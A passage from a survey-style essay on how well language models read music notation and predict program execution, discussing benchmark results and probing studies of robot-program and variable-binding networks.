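Spanio and colleagues compared the models' LilyPond text with real Baroque files, using a network trained on such text. They separately compared the rendered music on three statistics, such as how consistently it keeps to a scale. When the models were given no examples, DeepSeek-Coder's text was the closest of the four to the Baroque files, but its music was the furthest away. Sceptics expect this kind of gap, although the musical comparison includes only pieces that compiled, and fewer than half of DeepSeek-Coder's did.

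### The same exam in four notations

If a model converts every notation into one internal representation of music, it should do about equally well whichever notation it reads. *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Pond and Fujinaga, 2025) tested this with a Canadian music theory exam. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received nine of its ten questions in ABC, Humdrum, MEI and MusicXML, then took the exam again with short lessons and worked examples in the prompt. All three models accept images, but they received only text in this test.

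| Model | Prompt | ABC | Humdrum | MEI | MusicXML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Exam only | 41 | 39 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | With lessons | 48 | 54 | 60 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Exam only | 42 | 49 | 44 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With lessons | 57 | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Exam only | 39 | 19 | 30 | 34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | With lessons | 35 | 40 | 52 | 54 |

People who took exams at this level in 2024 averaged 88 per cent. Without lessons, each model did best in a different notation. The differences between notations are larger on individual questions. With lessons, Claude identified every cadence (the chords that close a phrase) in Humdrum, MEI and MusicXML but scored only 27 per cent in ABC. All the models got full marks for terminology and history in every notation, as expected for facts that don't depend on reading notes.

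Some of these differences come from the notations themselves. Here is the F sharp above middle C, as a quarter note in G major:

```
ABC:       F2
Humdrum:   4f#
MEI:       <note pname="f" oct="4" dur="4" accid.ges="s"/>
MusicXML:  <note><pitch><step>F</step><alter>1</alter>
           <octave>4</octave></pitch>
           <duration>1</duration><type>quarter</type></note>
```

In ABC, a reader has to remember the key signature to know that a note is sharp, while the other formats mark the sharp on the note itself. This may be one reason why Claude, with lessons, scored 53 per cent on intervals in ABC and 100 per cent in MusicXML. When a model has to write music, ABC can have the advantage. Without lessons, Claude scored 55 per cent for transposing a melody in ABC and zero in MEI and MusicXML. Pond and Fujinaga found that many wrong answers were unreadable files.

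In *Does Notation Matter?*, Poltronieri, Spanio and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a notation's content with better controls. They trained 26 small networks from scratch on the same collection of scores in MusicXML, MIDI or ABC, then trained probes to recognise 20 composers from the networks' hidden states. The best MusicXML network reached 78.1 per cent and the best MIDI network 74.8. MIDI doesn't record, for example, whether a composer wrote F sharp or G flat. When they converted all the test scores to MIDI before testing, which removed such details from every version, the figures were 73.5 for MusicXML and 74.3 for MIDI. MusicXML's advantage therefore came from the extra information in its files.

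The exam results still count against the idea that these models translate every notation equally well into a common form. They are compatible with the models having a shared knowledge of music but reading and writing notation unreliably. An experimenter could test this explanation by having a model translate a passage from ABC to MusicXML, checking the translation, and asking the same question about both versions. The exam is also small, with each question worth about a ninth of the marks, so one or two questions could account for moderate differences between total scores.

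### Bypassing the notation

A language model can also receive music from a specialised network instead of reading it as text. In *MIDI-LLaMA*, Yang, McCormack and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3 8B to answer questions about short piano clips and describe them. ABC-LLaMA read the clips as ABC text, and MIDI-LLaMA received them through *MusicBERT*. The researchers compared the wording of the models' outputs with reference texts using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1.

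| Model | Questions | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, not trained on the task | 0.011 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3 70B, not trained on the task | 0.015 | 0.142 |
| ABC-LLaMA | 0.540 | 0.261 |
| MIDI-LLaMA | 0.549 | 0.427 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that general-purpose language models can't handle symbolic music without adaptation. This conclusion is too strong, because a correct answer can also get a low score if its wording differs from the reference answer. The trained models had learned how the reference answers are usually worded.

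The comparison between ABC-LLaMA and MIDI-LLaMA is fairer. The two models answered questions about equally well, but MIDI-LLaMA wrote much better descriptions. Listeners preferred its descriptions for 58 of 100 clips and ABC-LLaMA's for 22. Some of this advantage may come from *MusicBERT*'s earlier training on millions of pieces, not from avoiding text. Neither model tests implicit knowledge, because both were trained directly on descriptions of music.

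### Leaving the calculations to a program

A model can fail to analyse a score because it misreads the notes or because it doesn't know what they mean. In *CSyMR*, Wang, Novack and colleagues (2026) used a program to do some of the reading. They collected 126 multiple-choice questions from college exams and a Reddit music theory forum, each requiring several steps, and gave the models the scores in Humdrum.

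GPT-4.1 mini got 50.8 per cent right when it answered directly and 57.9 per cent with written reasoning. The text-only DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 47.6 per cent when it answered directly. GPT-4.1 mini reached 61.1 per cent when it worked as an agent, planning its analysis in steps, and 66.7 per cent when it was also given 16 analysis functions for tasks such as estimating the key of a passage or labelling a chord.

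With the tools, the agent answered 84 questions correctly instead of 77. The tools helped most with editing and rewriting music, where its score rose from 13 to 19 out of 26, and with harmony, where it rose from 21 to 24 out of 31. On questions about genre and musicians, its score fell from 9 to 5 out of 14. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, since a program can identify a chord exactly but can't explain what defines a genre such as the waltz.

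In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini reasoned plausibly from pitches that weren't in the score, a mistake that correct theory can't fix. However, software had converted the scores from images, so the notation may have contained some errors before the model read it.

### Questions about complete scores

Short excerpts don't test whether a model can follow a whole piece. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Musical Score Understanding Benchmark*, wrote 1,800 open-ended questions about 150 scores, many of them famous works by composers such as Bach and Chopin. Each score has three questions at each of four levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall result, scored as follows from ABC:

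| Level | Subject | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Composer, key, tempo and other opening information | 65.3 |
| 2 | Notes and markings in particular bars | 56.0 |
| 3 | Chords and harmony | 38.7 |
| 4 | Texture and form | 37.8 |

Overall, Gemini got 49.4 per cent right from ABC and 23.4 per cent from PDF images of the same scores. Text is clearly easier to read than images, even for a model trained on images. *LLMs can read music, but struggle to hear it* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2026) makes a similar comparison between MIDI and audio.

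For each model, Dai and colleagues also counted the scores on which it got everything right. The best models managed this at level 1 for 25 to 35 per cent of scores, at levels 1 and 2 for fewer than 10 per cent, and at the first three levels for almost none. This looks like a collapse, but independent mistakes would produce about the same numbers. For Gemini they would give

$$0.653^3 \approx 0.28, \qquad 0.653^3 \times 0.560^3 \approx 0.05, \qquad 0.653^3 \times 0.560^3 \times 0.387^3 \approx 0.003.$$

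The result therefore provides little evidence of a separate difficulty with combining levels.

A more serious concern is that models may remember famous pieces. Dai and colleagues gave some small models only the titles, and Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, still answered between 23 and 30 per cent of the questions correctly at each level. They consider this too weak to explain the main results. But the questions are not multiple choice, so a quarter is a lot to get right without any music. Larger models probably know more about the works. GPT-5 achieved 38.4 per cent on both harmony and form when given the complete score, and testing it with only the titles would show how much of that result came from reading the music.

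### Music with less coverage in the training text

South Asian classical music probably makes up much less of the training text than Western music does, and it works differently. A melody follows a *raga*, which sets its permitted pitches and shapes its movement, and a *tala*, a repeating cycle of beats. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader, Sazzad and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models with 504 multiple-choice questions on theory, general knowledge and how to continue a song in ABC.

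Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.8, 89.4 and 85.2 per cent on the three parts. GPT-3.5 answered half of the theory questions correctly, and most open models answered between 23 and 40 per cent correctly. But the theory and general knowledge questions were in Bengali, so a low score on them could mean that a model knows little about ragas or that it reads Bengali badly.

The text-only Qwen2.5-32B scored 36.2 per cent on theory but 69.3 per cent on choosing a song's continuation. Kader and colleagues suspect that it was matching surface patterns, and the design of the questions supports this, because the wrong continuations came from other songs, often with a different rhythm. A model could therefore reject them without knowing the raga. In *ABC-Eval*, where all the options came from the same tune, no model did much better than 50 per cent. Qwen may well have a general sense of which fragments belong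 together, but the test doesn't show that it knows this tradition's rules.

*ChatMusician* scored 12.3, 11.9 and 1.9 per cent, well below chance. Kader and colleagues take this to confirm that training on Western ABC doesn't transfer to South Asian music. However, the model often repeated the question or wrote irrelevant Bengali, so the scores mostly reflect its failure to answer the questions.

Kader and colleagues also asked nine models to write songs in the style of one of two Bengali composers, Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam. Trained listeners judged 20 songs from each model. They recognised 19 of Gemini's songs as South Asian but only 8 as being in the requested style, the same number as for GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Some models kept almost perfectly to the requested scale without producing any songs in the right style. The listeners' ratings of style didn't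 agree closely. ABC notation also can't express the continuous glides between notes that are typical of ragas, so even a composer who knew the tradition well would lose some of its character by using it.

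## Predicting what a program will do

Questions about what a program does are rarely ambiguous, unlike questions about musical genre. An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, applies the language's formal semantics to each line, so an experimenter can answer almost any such question by running the program. The interpreter can also produce correct answers for any number of new programs and inputs. Training on images is less of a concern here than it was for drawing, since photographs are unlikely to teach a model what a list contains after a loop.

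### Writing a program and predicting one

Most programming tests have a model write code and then check whether the code works. A model can often pass by adapting a solution to a similar problem, without working out what each line does. Predicting the output of a given program leaves less room for this. Here is a slightly shortened function from a test by Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*:

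```
def f(nums):
    for i in range(1 - len(nums), 0):
        nums.append(nums[i])
    return nums
```

Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so `nums[-1]` is the last item. If the input is 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, the loop runs four times:

| `i` | Item at that position | List after the step |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 |
| −3 | 3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 |
| −2 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 |
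| −1 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6 |

GPT-4 output 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1, which is the result of reading all four items from the original list without accounting for the list's growth. So it apparently interpreted the instructions correctly but applied them to an out-of-date program state.

A model can get better at writing code without improving as much at predicting what code does. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B trained further on material derived from GPT models. This training raised its score on HumanEval, a popular test of writing short functions, from 53.7 to 73.2 per cent, but Gu and colleagues found no comparable improvement in predicting what programs do. Among models without such training, those that wrote code better also tended to predict its behaviour better.

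### From CRUXEval to longer programs

CRUXEval tests models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Code Llama wrote the functions, and the researchers kept only those that a good programmer could work out in about a minute. One task is to predict a function's output, and the other is to find any input that produces a given output. Neither task is multiple choice, so guessing would rarely succeed.

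In early 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63 per cent of the outputs and found 67 per cent of the inputs when it answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning, those figures rose to 82 and 75 per cent. The larger gain for outputs makes sense, because running a program forwards is a fixed series of steps, while finding an input requires working backwards.

The flagship models of late 2025 get about 99 per cent of the outputs right, so researchers have moved on to longer programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. For each case, models had to predict the final output of a shorter run and of a longer run. They also had to predict the values of several variables in the longer run, both partway through a loop and just after it. The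 models could not run any code. The scores are percentages of completed answers.

| Model | Written reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
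| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without written reasoning, Qwen did no worse on longer runs than on shorter ones and never got a state right, so its few correct outputs probably didn't come from following the program. Some contest programs print only a word or a small number, which a model might guess.

Large pieces of real software are harder still. In 30 cases that used one routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other settings answered none. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) tested models on whole code repositories. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 37 per cent. The models handled loops and branches in one place better than values passed between functions.

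### Written reasoning as step-by-step execution

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it must fit the whole run of the program into that computation. Written reasoning lets it record the program state after each step and read it back before the next. For the list function, it could write out the table row by row, and each new row would depend only on the previous row and one rule.

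The large gains from reasoning suggest that models are much better at predicting what individual instructions do than at carrying out a long series of them internally. The gains also mean that, in the successful cases, much of the program state is in the written text. Probes are needed to determine whether the hidden states contain it too.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model went through every step, however. One of the programs in the test by Chen and colleagues has this loop at its core, with the variables renamed here and all starting at zero:

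```
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

In the longer run, `S` is "01" repeated 501 times, and the right answer is 251,502. Working through the first few repetitions by hand gives totals of 2, 6, 12 and 20, which are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. After $k$ repetitions the total is

$$k(k+1), \qquad \text{so for } k = 501 \text{ it is } 501 \times 502 = 251{,}502.$$

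A model that noticed this could skip nearly all of the 1,002 steps. That would show a good understanding of the program, but a different kind from tracking its variables. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't distinguish the two.

The drop in accuracy on longer runs is also hard to attribute to length alone. In 2,397 comparisons of a shorter and a longer input to the same Python code, only the shorter input got a right answer in 528 cases, and only the longer input did in 147. But longer inputs can also involve bigger numbers, longer answers and different branches of the code.

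### Do two programs behave alike?

Two programs are equivalent only if they do the same thing on every possible input, so following one run is not enough to establish equivalence. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge equivalence, using 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages. Half of the pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table includes two text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model.

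| Difference between the programs | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names (Python) | 83.5 | 91.5 | 88.2 |
| Algorithm (Python) | 73.0 | 79.8 | 84.2 |
| Algorithm and variable names (Python) | 72.5 | 78.0 | 83.2 |
| Optimised instructions (x86-64 assembly) | 69.2 | 78.2 | 84.5 |
| Organisation of the work on a graphics chip (CUDA) | 50.7 | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| Removed lines, which may or may not matter (C) | 41.0 | 52.2 | 68.8 |
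| All pairs | 65.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |

The CUDA averages obscure a strong bias towards judging programs inequivalent. DeepSeek-R1 was right about 94 per cent of the inequivalent pairs but only 28 per cent of the equivalent ones. Each inequivalent pair contained code from different programs, whereas each equivalent pair contained reorganised versions of one program. A model that called any two very different-looking programs inequivalent would produce similar results.

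One follow-up supports that explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini had correctly judged that two CUDA programs were equivalent. Li and colleagues then deleted a line that makes parallel threads wait for one another. Without it, some threads could read data too early. o3-mini still called the programs equivalent, and did so again when they deleted a different line of the same kind instead. After a hint about the missing lines, it explained the problem correctly, so it evidently had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it.

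Asking models to reason step by step barely helped, and lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 65.0 to 63.3. The models trained to reason did best, so the training seems to matter more than the instruction. The bias towards "not equivalent" persists. On newer program pairs in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), a strong model recognised 93 per cent of inequivalent pairs but 80 per cent of equivalent pairs whose programs were structured differently.

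### Familiar text that has become wrong

Python lets a programmer give its built-in functions new names. This line swaps two of them:

```
len, print = print, len
```

From then on, `print` measures length and `len` displays things on the screen. To display the length of `x`, a programmer must write `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` now crashes.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a swap of this kind before each one. They compared the probabilities that language models gave to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a corrected version. Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability every time, and in the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models did so by a wider margin.

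This is partly a fair prediction of what people write, since such swaps hardly ever occur in real code. But chat models also failed when shown both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4 per cent of the time and Anthropic's models 10 to 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The prompt included the swap, so these models were following the usual meaning of the names even when the code contradicted it.

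Those models are now old, and newer tests change the rules more thoroughly. The benchmark in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives models a language's formal semantics as a list of written rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes the scores on it as uniformly low. However, the models had to write out long execution traces, so it is unclear how much of their difficulty came from the rules. In the 2026 test, models therefore only have to predict whether a program will finish or break a rule, and which rule. In some versions `+` means subtraction, so `5 + 2` is 3, and a model has to set aside what it has learned from ordinary code.

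### Recognising programs or running them

Short functions tend to resemble one another, and CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so a model could score well by remembering answers or by guessing from familiar names. GPT-4 seems to have guessed from names with a function that calls `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`. Despite the variable's name, this call removes `s` from the start of `prefix`. GPT-4 instead removed `prefix` from the start of `s`, even when it wrote out its reasoning.

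Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered CRUXEval to look for such shortcuts. They gave 684 of its 800 functions ten new inputs each. In separate tests on all 800, they rewrote the code without changing what it does, or replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones.

| Model | Original (684 functions) | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names |
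|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 64.9 | 62.9 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

New inputs are the best test for memorisation, because a rewritten or renamed program still has the same output as before. Gemini predicted the correct output on every input for 97 per cent of the functions, so memorised answers cannot be the main explanation for its score. The small Llama model is much less accurate, but its accuracy also drops only a little on new inputs.

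GPT-5.2's drop looks like a sign of memorisation, but its score also fell, to 76.2 per cent, when Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions and inputs and added instructions to consider data types and errors. The model may have memorised the exact published prompts, in which case any change would lower its score, or it may be sensitive to wording. Some of its new mistakes were predictions of errors that didn't occur, but the researchers could not explain the rest.

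Even GPT-5.2 does more than remember. It got about 80 per cent of the new inputs right. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have answered all ten correctly for only about

$$0.796^{10} \approx 0.10$$

or 10 per cent of the functions. It actually managed 56 per cent. Its mistakes are concentrated in certain functions, and for many others it seems to have a method that works whatever the input.

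A low score can also be due to the prompt. On inputs that make a function crash, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15 per cent of the time, perhaps because the original prompt called for an output value. The model got 81 per cent right when the prompt mentioned errors and gave an example of one.

### Training on recorded execution

Most code on the web doesn't come with the values its variables take as it runs. Meta's researchers thought this was a serious gap and trained the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to fill it. They ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line (*CWM*, 2025). They then trained the model to predict these recordings, called execution traces, as text. A trace is much like the table for the list function, except that it leaves out values that haven't changed.

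To measure the effect, they trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters with and without traces. SWE-bench Verified tests how well models fix bugs in real software.

| Training | CRUXEval outputs (%) | CRUXEval inputs (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| With traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |

The model had therefore learned a fair amount about what programs do from ordinary text, but far less than a network of this size can learn. Training on traces mostly improved its ability to predict a program's output from its input. Finding an input that produces a given output improved by only 5.7 points, and fixing bugs did not improve at all, which suggests that the model learned a particular skill from the traces rather than a deeper understanding of code.

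It is less certain that the intermediate states caused the improvement, because traces also provide practice with inputs and outputs. Gu and colleagues had earlier trained Code Llama 34B on about 140,000 functions with only their inputs and outputs, and its score for predicting outputs rose from 46 per cent to just under 70. Half of that training material used functions from the test with different inputs, so the comparison is rough. Training one model on full traces and another on the same runs without the intermediate states would show whether those states help.

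The finished Code World Model is still more accurate when it writes out its steps. It correctly predicted 87.7 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs when it wrote the full trace, but only 58.1 per cent when it had to give the returned value directly. It scored 94.3 per cent with ordinary written reasoning, but this used more than twice as many tokens as a trace. *Debugging code world models* (2026) found that the model failed mainly because some traces became too long for it to finish and because it made mistakes with operations on strings of characters, even in short programs.

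The Meta researchers also tested whether models could tell if a program would ever stop, which no finite trace can settle for a program that runs forever. With written reasoning, the Code World Model and the text-only Qwen3-32B both scored about 94 per cent, while always answering "it stops" would score 50. On these small programs, training on traces gave no apparent advantage.

The Code World Model learned from text alone, but its knowledge of program states is not implicit, because it was trained to predict them. It shows that a language model can learn to follow execution, but not that one will do so as a by-product of predicting ordinary code. The 8-billion-parameter model trained without traces is better evidence on that question, and it predicted fewer than half of the outputs. Newer models score far higher, but their developers rarely disclose whether they trained on traces, and reinforcement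 learning on programming tasks may also have taught them to follow programs. It is therefore unclear how much of this ability came from ordinary text.

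## Program states inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a model's output predictions alone whether it tracks program states internally. They can examine hidden states most directly in a network they train themselves on programs whose every state they know.

### A network trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used five instructions from Karel, a teaching language in which students steer a robot around a grid. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` change the number of markers on its square. The programs have no loops or branches, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

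They made each training text in three steps:

1. They generated a random program of 6 to 10 instructions.
2. They drew five random grids of 8 by 8 squares and ran the program on each one.
3. They wrote out the five starting grids and the five final grids, with one token per square, followed by the program.

The network had 350 million parameters and started from random weights. It learned only to predict the next token in 500,000 of these texts, which never showed a grid from the middle of a run. Jin and Rinard gave it new sets of starting and final grids and had it write a program for each set. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of its programs produced the right final grid in all five cases.

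The network learned to write working programs in three phases. For the first half of training its output was repetitive, and roughly 10 per cent of its programs worked. About a fifth of the way through training, it answered every request with `pickMarker` nine times. Over the next quarter its programs became much more varied, but the share that worked rose only to 25 per cent. In the last quarter their variety hardly changed, while the share that worked climbed above 90 per cent. The network therefore learned what programs look like well before it could write ones that worked. Its programs also became shorter on average than the random programs used to produce the grids, so it wasn't just reproducing the style of its training text.

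### Reading the robot's state

While the network wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its hidden states and ran the unfinished program alongside. They trained probes to predict which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting square, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

$$S = \sqrt[3]{A_{\text{direction}} \times A_{\text{position}} \times A_{\text{obstacle}}}.$$

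A linear probe scored 63.2 per cent. Two neural-network probes, with one and two hidden layers, scored 79.1 and 82.3 per cent. In the second half of training, the scores rose along with the share of working programs. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

The linear probe's 85.0 per cent accuracy on position after one instruction is less impressive than it sounds. The robot is still on its starting square unless that instruction was `move`, so a probe could do well by always predicting no movement.

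Recall can't explain all of it, though. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the network never saw the final grid of a shorter program, yet the probes could still read states from the first five steps. The largest probe's accuracy on position fell steadily from 93.3 per cent after one instruction to 74.9 per cent after five, as it would if small tracking errors accumulated. Recall may have helped with direction, where the linear probe improved from 51.5 per cent after five instructions to 59.9 per cent after six, the shortest program length in the training text.

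Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states that the program had not yet reached. For comparison, they calculated how often it would be correct to predict that the robot's current state would stay the same.

| Method | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
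| Assuming no change | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the largest probe beats the simple assumption, by 1.7 points, and only when predicting two steps ahead. But the comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, because the assumption is applied to the true current state. The probes' accuracy also declines much more slowly than the assumption's, so the hidden states probably contain some information about where the robot is going. This information need not be a detailed plan, since the prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot has to end up.

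### Swapping the meanings of the instructions

A powerful probe might be computing the program state itself, as in the example of adding up note lengths. The hidden states might contain only the starting grid and the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to carry out those instructions.

To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network, its programs and its hidden states as they were, and changed what the instructions meant. One version swapped left and right turns. The other gave all five instructions a new meaning:

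| Instruction | New meaning |
|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | Turn right |
| `putMarker` | Turn left |
| `turnRight` | Move forward |
| `turnLeft` | Turn right |
| `move` | Turn left |

They ran the same programs again under each set of meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. Here is a three-instruction program for a robot that starts at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby:

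| Instruction | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |

If the hidden states held only a list of instructions, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the original ones. If they held the robot's real position and direction, the new probe should be less accurate, because it would have to convert these into a different path.

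| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Accuracy dropped in every case. The accuracy gap between the original meanings and the left–right swap was close to zero while the network's output was still babble, and grew only as the network learned to write working programs. This timing is good evidence that the gap reflects something in the network, because the probes had the same capacity throughout.

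The size of the drops is harder to interpret. Swapping left and right lowered the largest probe's score by only 1.7 points. But in the example, the swapped path is the mirror image of the real one, so a powerful probe could find the real state and reflect it. A small drop is therefore compatible with either explanation.

Changing all five meanings produced larger drops, but it also made the probe's task harder. Under the original meanings, the two marker instructions don't affect the robot's position or direction, so a probe doesn't need them. Under the new meanings, both turn the robot. A probe that had only a list of instructions would then have to track five of them instead of three, and might well make more errors.

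The final grids also complicate the results. They show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, which could help a probe for those meanings even if the network never tracked the steps in between. Jin and Rinard therefore blanked out the final grids, fed the network the original random programs, and probed for the state after the latest instruction it had read. The gap between the original meanings and those with left and right swapped nearly vanished. The linear probe scored 60.5 per cent with the original meanings and 59.8 with the swapped ones, and the largest probe scored 82.5 and 82.4. With all five meanings changed, the scores were still clearly lower, at 51.5 and 77.7. However, the network had never seen blank final grids in training, so they may have disrupted whatever tracking it normally does.

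Jin and Rinard developed a stricter control in a companion paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024). This control requires the alternative meanings to be at least as easy to learn as the original ones. They write that the controls in the first version of the robot study (2023) don't meet this requirement. In a similar experiment, they therefore rotated the meanings of only three instructions, so that `turnRight` meant turn left, `turnLeft` meant move and `move` meant turn right. This still leaves two turns, one move and two marker instructions.

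The two larger probes still did better with the original meanings, by about 12 and 15 points for states at depths that the network had seen as final grids. For other depths, the gaps were about 4 and 7 points, even though the raw accuracies were higher. Swapping only left and right again gave a gap of around zero. Together, the two studies give fairly strong evidence that the hidden states reflect the difference between moving and turning, but weaker evidence that they record which way the robot turned.

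### What the robot study leaves open

Straight-line programs for a robot are much simpler than ordinary code, in which a line may run many times or not at all. The training text was also more informative than most published code because it gave five examples of what each program does. Even sceptics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have conceded that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with tests.

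The most important gap is that Jin and Rinard didn't run a causal test, in which they would edit the network's hidden states and see whether it wrote a different program. Other researchers had run this kind of test on a network trained on Othello moves. Rinard said in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that the results are consistent with the network using its internal model, but that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

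### Following a variable to its value

A study of variables does include such edits. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a much smaller network, with 37.8 million parameters, on programs like this:

```
k = 2
c = 7
j = k
b = c
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `w`. To answer, the network has to trace `w` to `j`, `j` to `k`, and `k` to 2, while ignoring `b` and `c`. The real programs had 17 lines, and the answer was one to four steps away. By the end of training the network got more than 99.9 per cent of new programs right.

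The network began by guessing digits, with an accuracy of about 12 per cent. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent when it started answering with the number on the first line or, failing that, often the second. This shortcut worked surprisingly well because the longest chains in these programs tended to start near the top. The network learned to follow chains wherever they started only later in training.

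To find out how the network did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from the 2 above to a 5, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the hidden state at one token and one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer switched from 2 to 5, that hidden state must have been passing the number along.

In programs that the shortcut couldn't solve, the number appeared first on the line that assigned it, then, in successively deeper layers, on later lines that referred to it. Particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, moved it along the chain. One head handled both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network had a partly reusable procedure rather than a separate trick for every length of chain.

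Wu and colleagues also found that digits and variable names occupied different parts of the hidden states. Swapping only the part for digits changed the answer as intended 92 per cent of the time, and swapping the part for names did so 87 per cent of the time. The network therefore used both parts to produce its answers.

The network also kept its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still carried the answer almost directly to the end of the program, and it used the general procedure only when needed. A model can therefore have both a systematic method and a crude rule of thumb. Wu and colleagues think that even the systematic method tracks only what the network needs to follow references, not the full state of the program. They could not trace the process all the way through the four-step chains.

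### Tracking changes without simulating each step

Following references in a fixed list is easier than tracking a state that keeps changing. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied state tracking in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using shuffled objects. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two gives B, A, C, and swapping the last two then gives B, C, A. The model receives a long series of such rearrangements and has to predict the order after each one. Many problems that involve tracking a state, including some in computer code, can be turned into shuffles of five objects.

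A person would probably update the order after every shuffle. A transformer that did one update per layer would need about a hundred layers for a hundred shuffles. There is a quicker way, which relies on the fact that two shuffles can be merged before anyone knows where the cups are. The two swaps above amount to moving the first cup to the end, whatever the cups' starting order. If every layer merges neighbouring stretches, the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$ can hold

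$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_{t-1}\,a_t,$$

the combined effect of the latest $2^l$ shuffles. Seven layers then cover 128 shuffles.

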